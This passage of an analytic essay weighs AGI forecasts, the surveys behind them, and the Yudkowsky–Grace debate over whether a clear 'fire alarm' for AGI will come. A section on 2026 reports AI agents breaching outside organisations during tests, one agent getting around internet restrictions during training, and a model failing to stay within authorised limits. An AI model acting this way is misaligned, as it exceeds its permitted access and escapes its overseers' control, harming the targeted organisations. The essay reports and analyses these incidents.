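|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
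| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest row is already out of date, because the researchers answered the survey before OpenAI had released o3, let alone Astra. Portfolio notes that the survey also probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey team got its names.

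It is fair to report that experts in the 2023 survey expect human-level AI by 2047, based on the question about tasks, or by 2116, based on the question about occupations. Most people hear only the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that it had been reported far more widely than the later one. When the analysis pooled the answers to both questions, the median was 2073.

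A single median also doesn't show what the researchers thought about the near future. Anyone who read the 2016 median as "not for 45 years" missed that the same group gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2025, only nine years away. By 2023 the 50% date had moved 14 years earlier, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the 10% date at 2027, two years later.

### Who gives which date

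Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America within 74. Seniority and number of citations made no detectable difference. Researchers with the same training read much the same papers wherever they took their first degree, so differences in what they knew about AI don't easily explain the 44-year gap. A third said they had given the timing of human-level AI little or very little thought, and only 8% had given it a great deal.

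The same researchers, whose median career had lasted six years, did feel the field was speeding up. About two-thirds said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and about a tenth said the first half.

Ten years later the differences between groups were still large. In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The second gap may partly reflect differences between jobs, since a programmer's work is easier for AI than a nurse's. That can't explain the first gap, because both groups were forecasting the same event. Anthropic's staff know more about AI than the public does,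 but they also work for a company that sells it.

Expertise alone doesn't explain the split. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the big AI companies. Although they disagreed about timing, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

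Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers must believe both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. They may have good reason to expect a breakthrough soon, but nobody can predict its date by extrapolating from past trends.

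*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates also assumed that AGI would come before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%, so without the assumption, the date by which AGI is 50% likely would be later still.

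Readers can misread such figures even when the forecasters answered carefully. An earlier report from the Forecasting Research Institute seemed to give a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, and *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to *say* in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert could predict that and still be almost certain that progress would be slow, if they thought that share of the panel would call even slow progress rapid.

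### Forecasts that have come due

The researchers surveyed in 2016 also estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and they erred in both directions. They expected an AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in about 2050. That looks far too late now that Astra can solve nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, which looks too early, given how much help home robots still needed in 2026.

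Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament mostly underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuaLITY (reading long texts). Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

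An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters' estimate was bad. They were also too low on the three benchmarks, which counts against them, but the same surge in language models lay behind all four results, so these don't amount to four separate mistakes. The experts did somewhat better, giving the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Soon after their 2021 debate, Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, so the result favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one.

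The institute's newer panel made a similar mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming-contest problems, where the median forecast was 14% and the result was 33%. Scores on such tests depend on which problems are in the set and how many attempts a model gets, so progress may not explain the whole difference. Forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting the best score to reach 60% or more by 2030.

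Forecasts for a single year have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The forecasters were basically right on two and fairly close on two more. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test called Cybench, they were 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that many had explained their forecasts by saying the benchmark seemed hard, rather than by extending the existing trend. Yudkowsky warned about this feeling, and people's habit of underestimating exponential growth may have made it worse.

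In December 2024, a forecaster writing for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, recorded her predictions for 2025. Her predictions were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

People who make bold predictions in public tend to be too early. In autumn 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal, among five well-known forecasts that had come due. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

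Some of these failed predictions were close. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a claim that one of OpenAI's o-series models had a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving any of the prize problems by 2040. The 60% prediction was off by about a year, while the experts' estimate may have been too low, since the proof came fourteen years before their deadline. Whether the proof counts as AI solving the problem depends on how much of the credit goes to Alpöge.

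A bigger test comes in early 2027, when Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would exist. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance, but said the company deserved some credit for making a prediction at all. It said it would have been better if Anthropic had also made predictions for the years in between, which people could have checked by now. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its researchers, so the forecast would probably need exceptionally fast progress over the following few months to come true.

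### Dates that moved

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI slipped from 2027 to 2028 during 2025 and 2026, while every major index of AI capability went up. On 26 July 2026, the median was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters.

The question's criteria explain some of this. A single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. AI systems reached about 90% on the original schemas in 2019. But no company earns anything by testing its best model on a forty-year-old video game under those rules, so the question could stay open long after some model could pass. A forecaster could reasonably choose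 a later date each year just because nobody had run the tests.

The slip also fits the example of the twenty-sided die. The median was about two years away in 2025 and still about two years away in July 2026. Forecasters who thought the event had a constant chance of around 28% a year would have produced the same pattern. The medians don't show which explanation is right, or whether the crowd was merely slow to update.

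Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline estimates have moved both earlier and later. He is the lead author of AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication it was no longer quite his median, as the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* indicates: "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

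In December 2025 the group released a new model, which gave later dates again. The following month it published a post correcting misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. Kokotajlo then estimated that AI could take over a company's programming by late 2029. By April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he had brought that estimate forward to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than he had thought. In Patel's debate he expected superintelligence in 2027, as in the scenario.

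Conservation of expected evidence implies that a good forecaster's date should sometimes move later and sometimes earlier, so a date that keeps moving the same way is more suspicious than one that goes back and forth. The survey date for machines doing every task has moved earlier in each new round, by 1 year, then 13, then 5. Three moves in one direction could easily be chance, but they could also mean that researchers update too slowly.

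### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, and the scenario's climax would come in mid-2029.

The 65% depends on several decisions. The forecast for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work, scored only 17%. After the authors published the scenario, METR released a trial in which AI slowed sixteen developers down. The trial persuaded the authors that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. By late 2025, they thought uplift had reached about the level they had first assumed for the start of the year. They graded the forecast by comparing this new estimate with the uncorrected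 starting point, so the score left out most of the year's progress. One author explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected a change of mind about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was rising.

The same reply explains that a score of 80%, which a critic had taken to be for revenue, was an average of revenue and company valuations. Revenue alone was ahead of the scenario. Choosing or weighting the measures differently would have given a different estimate of the pace.

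The explicit forecast was too fast by about a third, while the 2022 tournament was too slow. The one-year-ahead forecasts for 2025 were closer than either, but they were easier to make because there was less time for them to go wrong. Nobody has compared a model's long-range forecasts with a panel's on the same questions and waited for the outcomes, so it is too early to say that models do better than people's intuitions.

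Kokotajlo's best-known success is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021 as a year-by-year story rather than a calculation. Nearly all of it was right, according to Astral Codex Ten. US limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. This verdict comes from a co-author of AI 2027, and one good story doesn't show that stories in general are reliable. Lifland told AXRP that adding detail makes any scenario less likely to be exactly right but gives people something specific to check.

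The best reason to prefer an explicit model is that people can check its parts. When AI 2027 proved wrong about uplift, its forecasters could see which number to change. But nobody can tell whether a researcher who answered "2047" in the 2023 survey misjudged computing power, misjudged how hard the remaining problems are, or simply picked a number that felt respectable.

Forecasters still have to choose the numbers that go into a model. Suppose the best AI can do tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the length of task it can handle doubles every four months. If taking over AI research requires handling tasks of one working year, about 2,000 hours, AI will get there in two and a half years. If it requires a hundred working years, that will take nearly five. With a doubling time of six months, the answers are about four years and seven. METR's measurements can narrow down the doubling time,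 but the required task length is a matter of judgement, much like the survey respondents' estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that particular abilities can appear suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily.

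## Would people act on a sign that can be disputed?

Any sign that AGI is near will probably be open to argument, since even careful forecasters have to make judgement calls that others can reject. Yudkowsky thinks people respond badly to ambiguous danger. Each person tries to seem calm while checking whether anyone else is worried, so the group concludes that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and Yudkowsky's main evidence for it is an experiment with smoke.

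### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave students a questionnaire and then pumped white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who pretended not to care, and only one of the ten reported it. In eight groups of three ordinary students, only three of the 24 students reported it, and only one did so in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

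If each student in a group of three had behaved as they would alone, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups. Someone did in only three of the eight groups (38%), which is what we would expect if each student had about a 15% chance of reporting it. With only eight groups, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 98%.

Most of the students who stayed said afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. They took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and some thought it was smog meant to suggest city life. Two thought it was "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. The students who stayed were right that nothing was burning, but most of the students who sat alone had gone to tell someone anyway.

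Latané and Darley thought that people who see others relaxing fail to recognise a possible danger. Yudkowsky thinks people mainly don't want to look panicky. On his account, the students felt uneasy and told themselves they were unsure about the fire, but were really worried about what the others would think.

If calm colleagues have changed what an AI researcher believes, better evidence could change it back. If the researcher is already worried but too embarrassed to say so, more evidence may not help until speaking up becomes acceptable. People would stay silent in both cases, so we can't tell from the reporting rates which explanation is right. An experimenter could find out more by having each student bet privately on whether there was a fire.

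### Later research on bystanders

Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations of this research, and called the size of the effect "blatant". It looks more moderate in *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), which pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if half of all people would help when alone, roughly 36% would help with others present.

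The bystander effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when the others present weren't strangers, and when those others were ordinary participants instead of actors playing passive bystanders. The smoke experiment's most quoted figure, one student in ten, comes from the version with actors, so it probably exaggerates how much real groups hold people back.

The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Fischer's group in which participants could help a woman when a man became violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants helped if they were alone and 6% if they had company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* says the 2011 analysis shows that the bystander effect "does not hold" in violent or dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues made a weaker claim. They found that danger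 weakened the effect on average and that company didn't reduce helping in certain dangerous cases.

Research outside the laboratory is more encouraging. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examines surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in. Each extra bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. A larger crowd may therefore be more likely to include someone who helps, even if each person in it is less likely to act.

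*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* concludes from this and similar work that getting bystanders to step in is not the key problem in serious emergencies. It also cites a study in which intervention was unrelated to how dangerous the incident could become, which seems to conflict with the 2011 analysis. Both findings could be right if people respond to how clear an emergency is. A shoving match is easy to recognise even when it isn't very dangerous, but what looks like smoke from a vent might be steam.

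AI is more like the smoke, because people disagree about whether there is an emergency. One bystander can be enough to break up a fight, just as one researcher can be enough to raise a warning about AI. But a single company that slows down may achieve little if its rivals carry on.

### What a fire alarm adds

Yudkowsky says he can't remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire. He considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people who would sit and look at the smoke get up when they hear the alarm. He concludes that the alarm's main function is to create common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody risks looking foolish by walking out.

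Suppose three office workers have each smelled smoke, and each would leave if sure that the others had smelled it too. They see one another typing and stay. Once one of them says "I can smell smoke" and the others agree, all three can leave. They have a little more evidence of a fire, but the bigger change is that each now knows the others smelled smoke too.

Yudkowsky thinks no development in AI short of AGI itself could serve as a clear signal to act, because people will always be able to argue about what it means. He suggests that anyone who says the date of AGI is too uncertain to act on imagine a world where everyone shares their probability for AGI and agrees on the right response. If acting would feel much easier there, he says, uncertainty about the date isn't really why they hesitate.

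The test is useful but not decisive, because even someone who didn't mind looking foolish could have good reasons to act in the imagined world but wait in the real one. In the imagined world, other people's agreement would be evidence that the estimate was right, and a plan everyone followed would achieve more than one person acting alone.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even when an alarm rang. She also collected tweets from people ignoring alarms at an airport, a hospital and elsewhere. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. Grace isn't sure how well supported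 that explanation is.

Research on evacuations mostly supports her view that an alarm is often not enough. *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* says that people may not hear or recognise an alarm, or may have stopped believing it after too many drills and false alarms. During a real fire in a New York apartment building, residents heard the alarm but did not react immediately. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* reports that people can take up to nine minutes longer to respond in residential drills than in office drills, perhaps because offices have louder alarms, trained staff and fire wardens.

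Other people can delay someone's response even after an alarm. Bode, Holl and colleagues (2015), in *Disentangling the Impact of Social Groups on Response Times and Movement Dynamics*, found that people in social groups took longer to start moving. Embarrassment could explain the delay, but groups also need time to agree on what to do. According to *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, experiments in a cinema showed that seeing others stay put could keep people from leaving. The same review cites a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on what they learned from others, so AI researchers may be less easily calmed by their colleagues than the students were.

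In an experiment described in *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, a bus stopped in a tunnel and artificial smoke began to surround it. The passengers talked about the smoke but stayed in their seats. A siren sounded after 13 seconds and alarmed all of them, but still nobody got up. The first nine decided to leave at 27 seconds, after a recorded voice had told everyone to go to the nearest exit, and the next few followed 23 seconds later. The passengers knew they were in an evacuation experiment, so they may have been waiting for instructions. But the siren was a public alarm that everyone heard, and nobody moved until the voice told them what to do.

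Grace thinks fire alarms help in several ways, and she would rank authority and simple information above common knowledge. An alarm can wake people who are asleep. In a university dormitory, it means someone in charge will be annoyed with anyone who stays. The noise may be unbearable, so even the calmest person has a reason to leave. An alarm also lets a worried person justify leaving by citing something other than their own fear.

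Most of these can work a little at a time, and Grace thinks AI already has some of them. In 2021 a person could say "have you seen GPT-3?" instead of "AI seems scary to me", or mention that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Each such remark made it slightly easier for the next person to express worry.

| | Yudkowsky | Grace |
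|---|---|---|
| Why people underreact | They fear looking foolish and mistake this for uncertainty | The same fear, but it slows people down without stopping them |
| What changes before AGI | Very little, because every sign stays arguable | Evidence and opinion keep shifting |
| What could free people to act | A fire alarm, which will not come | Many partial aids, such as allies, authority and impersonal evidence |
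| What a person should do | Act now, without waiting for agreement | Judge the evidence, correct for the pull towards calm, and make fear less shameful |

### Escalation without an alarm

Societies have often responded to a risk without a moment when everybody agreed. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that CFCs, chemicals used in fridges and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer, and several countries then banned some uses of them. Grace points out that smaller groups must already have been worried enough to investigate. She compares this to one person smelling smoke, going to look for a fire and coming back to tell their friends.

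Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also started with a few people worried about particular experiments. It grew until scientists held a conference at Asilomar to discuss the risks, although some of their colleagues opposed them to the end.

Hiroshima is a harder case. It's hard to think of a more public sign of danger than an atomic bomb destroying a city, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. Grace admits she doesn't know the details and that surrendering may not be much like leaving a burning building. Still, the example suggests that people can all know about a danger without agreeing on what to do next.

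These cases show that people can act on disputed evidence, but not that they will act in time. The international treaty limiting CFCs came in 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report, which was soon enough because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. Covid also led to rising concern and a good deal of action, but the virus spread faster than people could reach agreement. The process Grace describes has time to work if AGI is decades away. If it is two years away, people could be right about the danger and increasingly worried, yet still act too late.

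Grace also describes how worrying can become easier as more people do it. The first person to leave the room takes the biggest social risk, the second already has company, and eventually the people outside may start looking down on those who stayed. Concern then shows which side someone is on, and their side determines whether they would be embarrassed to seem afraid or unafraid.

This is why she thought an announcement that Stephen Hawking considered AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was. Few people could judge what the victory meant, but anyone could see that a famous physicist had risked his reputation.

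### The summer and autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside computer systems without authorisation during tests. Anthropic disclosed breaches at three organisations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research all published reports on the same day about the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026). People could learn of these events from published accounts, without relying on rumour or an engineer's feeling.

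The companies took some action quickly. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, Altman and Musk publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, which came close to Grace's example of Hawking. Whatever their motives, the three made it much harder to dismiss worry about fast AI progress as something only outsiders felt. Later that month Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council.

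By October it was common knowledge, at least among people who followed AI, that advanced agents had escaped their makers' control and that the heads of several leading companies wanted a slower pace. People still disagreed about whether AGI was close and about what the incidents meant. Some took them as a warning about AI itself and others as a failure to lock down a test. Jackson, the research director who stressed that the models had been pursuing a task people had set, was closer to the second view.

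People disagreed most sharply about what to do. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that his company had held back a model. By mid-September, President Trump had dismissed the idea of guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

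On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. People who disagreed about slowing down could all sign it, so it is weak evidence that they had come to agree about the danger.

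### Embarrassment or competition

Fire alarms are a poor guide to this disagreement in one important way, because a person who leaves a burning building is better off whatever the others do, while a company that stops work on AI may fall behind if others continue.

Suppose two AI companies both think that racing is dangerous, but each would most like to keep going while the other pauses. Both will keep going, even if the danger is common knowledge between them. Now suppose instead that each would pause if it knew the other would. Then a public promise could be enough, because each company lacks only confidence that the other will pause, and common knowledge provides that.

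The companies' actions in 2026 suggest that both problems were present. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first unilaterally, and Altman promised to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind, but slowing down puts it at a greater disadvantage. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition explains that decision better than embarrassment does. The legal speed limits that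 Amodei proposed in November would bind his competitors too.

### How the 2017 prediction has fared

Yudkowsky predicted that, before the end, it would never be common knowledge that people could talk about AGI as imminent and act on it "without fear of looking stupid or frightened". By late 2026, the part about talking looks wrong, at least within the industry and the technology press, unless AGI really is about to arrive. People there are no longer dismissed as cranks for forecasting AGI within a few years. People are more likely to be ridiculed for announcing that AGI has already arrived, as Huang was.

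Grace's model fits how the change came about. Field and colleagues found in their 2025 interviews that worry was already respectable among leading researchers. The incidents of 2026 and Amodei's essay made this existing worry louder and more public.

The part of Yudkowsky's prediction about whether people would act has held up better. Companies paused some work and governments held talks, though almost every step was temporary, voluntary or disputed, and there was no coordinated withdrawal. But he expected embarrassment to hold people back, and by the autumn many of those with the most power to slow AI down had openly said they were worried. Competition and politics explain the limits of their caution better than embarrassment does.

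Yudkowsky also expected any general panic to come from something like a Hollywood film and to focus on fairly trivial dangers. The alarm of 2026 never became a general panic, so this prediction hasn't really been tested. Still, real AI systems caused the alarm, and the main fear was that people might lose control of them, which is the danger he cares about most.

### Does a shock make people competent?

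Another reason Yudkowsky expects little from warning signs is what he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords in plain text won't become careful after thieves steal a hundred million of those passwords. In his view, a country able to respond well to the theft would have been able to prevent it.

Events at OpenAI give this some support. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, less than seven weeks after its agents' attack began. On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, so the attack had clearly not led OpenAI to make its controls good enough.

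OpenAI responded much more broadly to the September incident, though. It stopped the affected run, then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor to Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

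Yudkowsky could point out that OpenAI needed a second failure before it took the larger step. Grace could reply that people normally respond to risk this way, a bit more strongly each time the evidence gets worse. Both descriptions fit, and they differ mainly on whether a third failure would still leave time to respond. A company that learns from each incident can become safe if every incident is small enough to survive, but social courage can't guarantee that they will be.

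Governments also acted unevenly. In late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios describes in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In early October, although he had refused to slow AI down, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

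## Preparing without a reliable signal

People who can't count on a clear warning still have to decide when to start preparing for AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues against waiting by comparing AGI to an alien spaceship. If astronomers spotted one and worked out that it would land in thirty years, he says, people would start thinking about it today, even though thirty years is a long time.

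Yudkowsky uses the comparison in his 2017 essay and adds that someone with a good reason to wait should have a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start each job. He suspects that people without one are procrastinating. He says anyone who thinks it is too early for useful work should spend two hours trying to think of some.

In the comparison, though, astronomers have seen the ship and know when it will land. One reader of the essay pointed out that the space industry has no alarm for alien invasions, because nobody knows whether aliens exist. That objection was stronger in 2017 than in 2026, when well-informed people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Not knowing the date isn't a reason to wait either, since AGI could come earlier than expected. Still, Russell's point only shows that people should start thinking about AGI, which costs very little. It doesn't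 establish how much a government should spend thirty years ahead.

### Saying "later"

Yudkowsky also doubts that people who wait will act when the time comes. In MIRI's early days, he noticed that people who had donated one year usually donated the next, while people who had planned to donate "next year" often put it off again. He calls saying "later" addictive, and expects people who delay work on AI safety to keep delaying it.

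But some students said "later", gave nothing for years, then got good jobs and started donating. A simpler explanation for the pattern could be that keen donors give every year and reluctant ones never do, whatever they say about their plans.

Yudkowsky's remedy is sensible in either case. He told students who planned to give later to donate about $5 every three months, changing the amount and the recipient each time, so that they got used to making the decision. Similarly, he suggests that researchers who plan to work on AI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months devising their best plan for making AGI safe, and publish it.

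### How early work can go wrong

The best reason to wait is that people may prepare for the wrong kind of AI. Anthropic (2026) recalls that when it wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. Work in 2023 to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers would have done little to prevent the break-ins of summer 2026.

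Early warnings can also make people take later ones less seriously. Grace once had to leave an Oxford dormitory for so many fire alarms in quick succession that by the last one she was fairly unconcerned about fire. Even accurate warnings can have this effect. If a forecaster correctly warns of a 10% risk on ten occasions, nothing will happen on about nine of them, and people who remember only that she warned them will think she is usually wrong.

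The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policy version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", because AI's abilities are growing quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. Governments that act too slowly may expose people to harm, and those that act before they understand the technology may design bad policies, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated its advisory panel, according to its chair's page on the report.

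The experts couldn't say how much time governments have to prepare. The law firm Wiggin quotes their view that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically".

Waiting for better evidence may not help, as Anthropic's experience shows. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that Anthropic has more powerful models by the time they finish.

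### When waiting is worth it

An invented example shows what the decision to wait for a sign or start now depends on. Suppose preparing for AGI takes four years. There is a 30% chance that a sign gives six years' notice, a 50% chance that it gives two years and a 20% chance that it gives none. People who wait for the sign will finish in time only if they get six years, so waiting succeeds 30% of the time. Starting now succeeds only 60% of the time, because some of the early work may suit the wrong kind of AI. Starting now costs 20, and being ready avoids a loss of 100.

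Starting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40, and waiting is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. Starting now is better by 10, even though it fails in two cases out of five.

That is a narrow margin. Waiting becomes the better choice if any one of these figures changes enough while the others stay the same:

| Figure | In the example | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting now | 20 | above 30 |
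| Chance that early preparation works | 60% | below 50% |
| Chance of six years' notice | 30% | above 40% |
| Size of the loss | 100 | below about 67 |
| Chance that AGI causes the loss if nobody is ready | 100% | below about 67% |
| Time that preparation takes | 4 years | 2 years or less |

The result depends most on preparation time. If two years were enough, waiting would succeed 80% of the time and be worth 80, twice as much as starting now.

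Whether to start preparing now depends on both the size of the loss and its probability. If AGI had only a 50% chance of causing the loss, starting now would be worth 10 and waiting 15. But if the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, starting now would be better as long as that chance was above about 7%. So two people can agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about when to start preparing, because one expects a catastrophe and the other expects ordinary disruption.

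The example favors waiting in some ways. It leaves out what people spend after they see the sign. If they spend 20 after getting six years' notice, waiting is worth only 24. They also have to agree within two years on what the sign means, or they will have less than four years left to prepare. If they manage that only half the time, waiting succeeds 15% of the time.

People could also do part of the work now. Suppose half of it would be useful for any kind of AGI, takes two years and costs 10. Two years' notice would then be enough to finish the rest, so the plan would succeed 80% of the time. By the same accounting, this plan is worth 70, more than either starting everything now or waiting. It works only if people can tell in advance which half will be useful. Protecting AI models from theft is a plausible candidate, because stolen models would make many dangers worse.

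### Alarms that people build

Yudkowsky writes as if a fire alarm for AGI would have to be an event clear enough for everyone to recognise. Grace replies that fire alarms have to be built. Somebody decided beforehand how much smoke should set one off, made the alarm unpleasantly loud and taught people to leave when they heard it. She thinks AI has no alarm because nobody has built one. Half-seriously, she suggests having alarms blare from every building when GPT-7 is ready, until the responsible authorities have checked that the model is safe.

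An alarm of this kind also helps people avoid embarrassment. A person who writes a cautious rule long before any emergency doesn't look frightened. People can set such a rule for themselves by saying that they aren't worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings. When it rings, they can go outside simply because they said they would.

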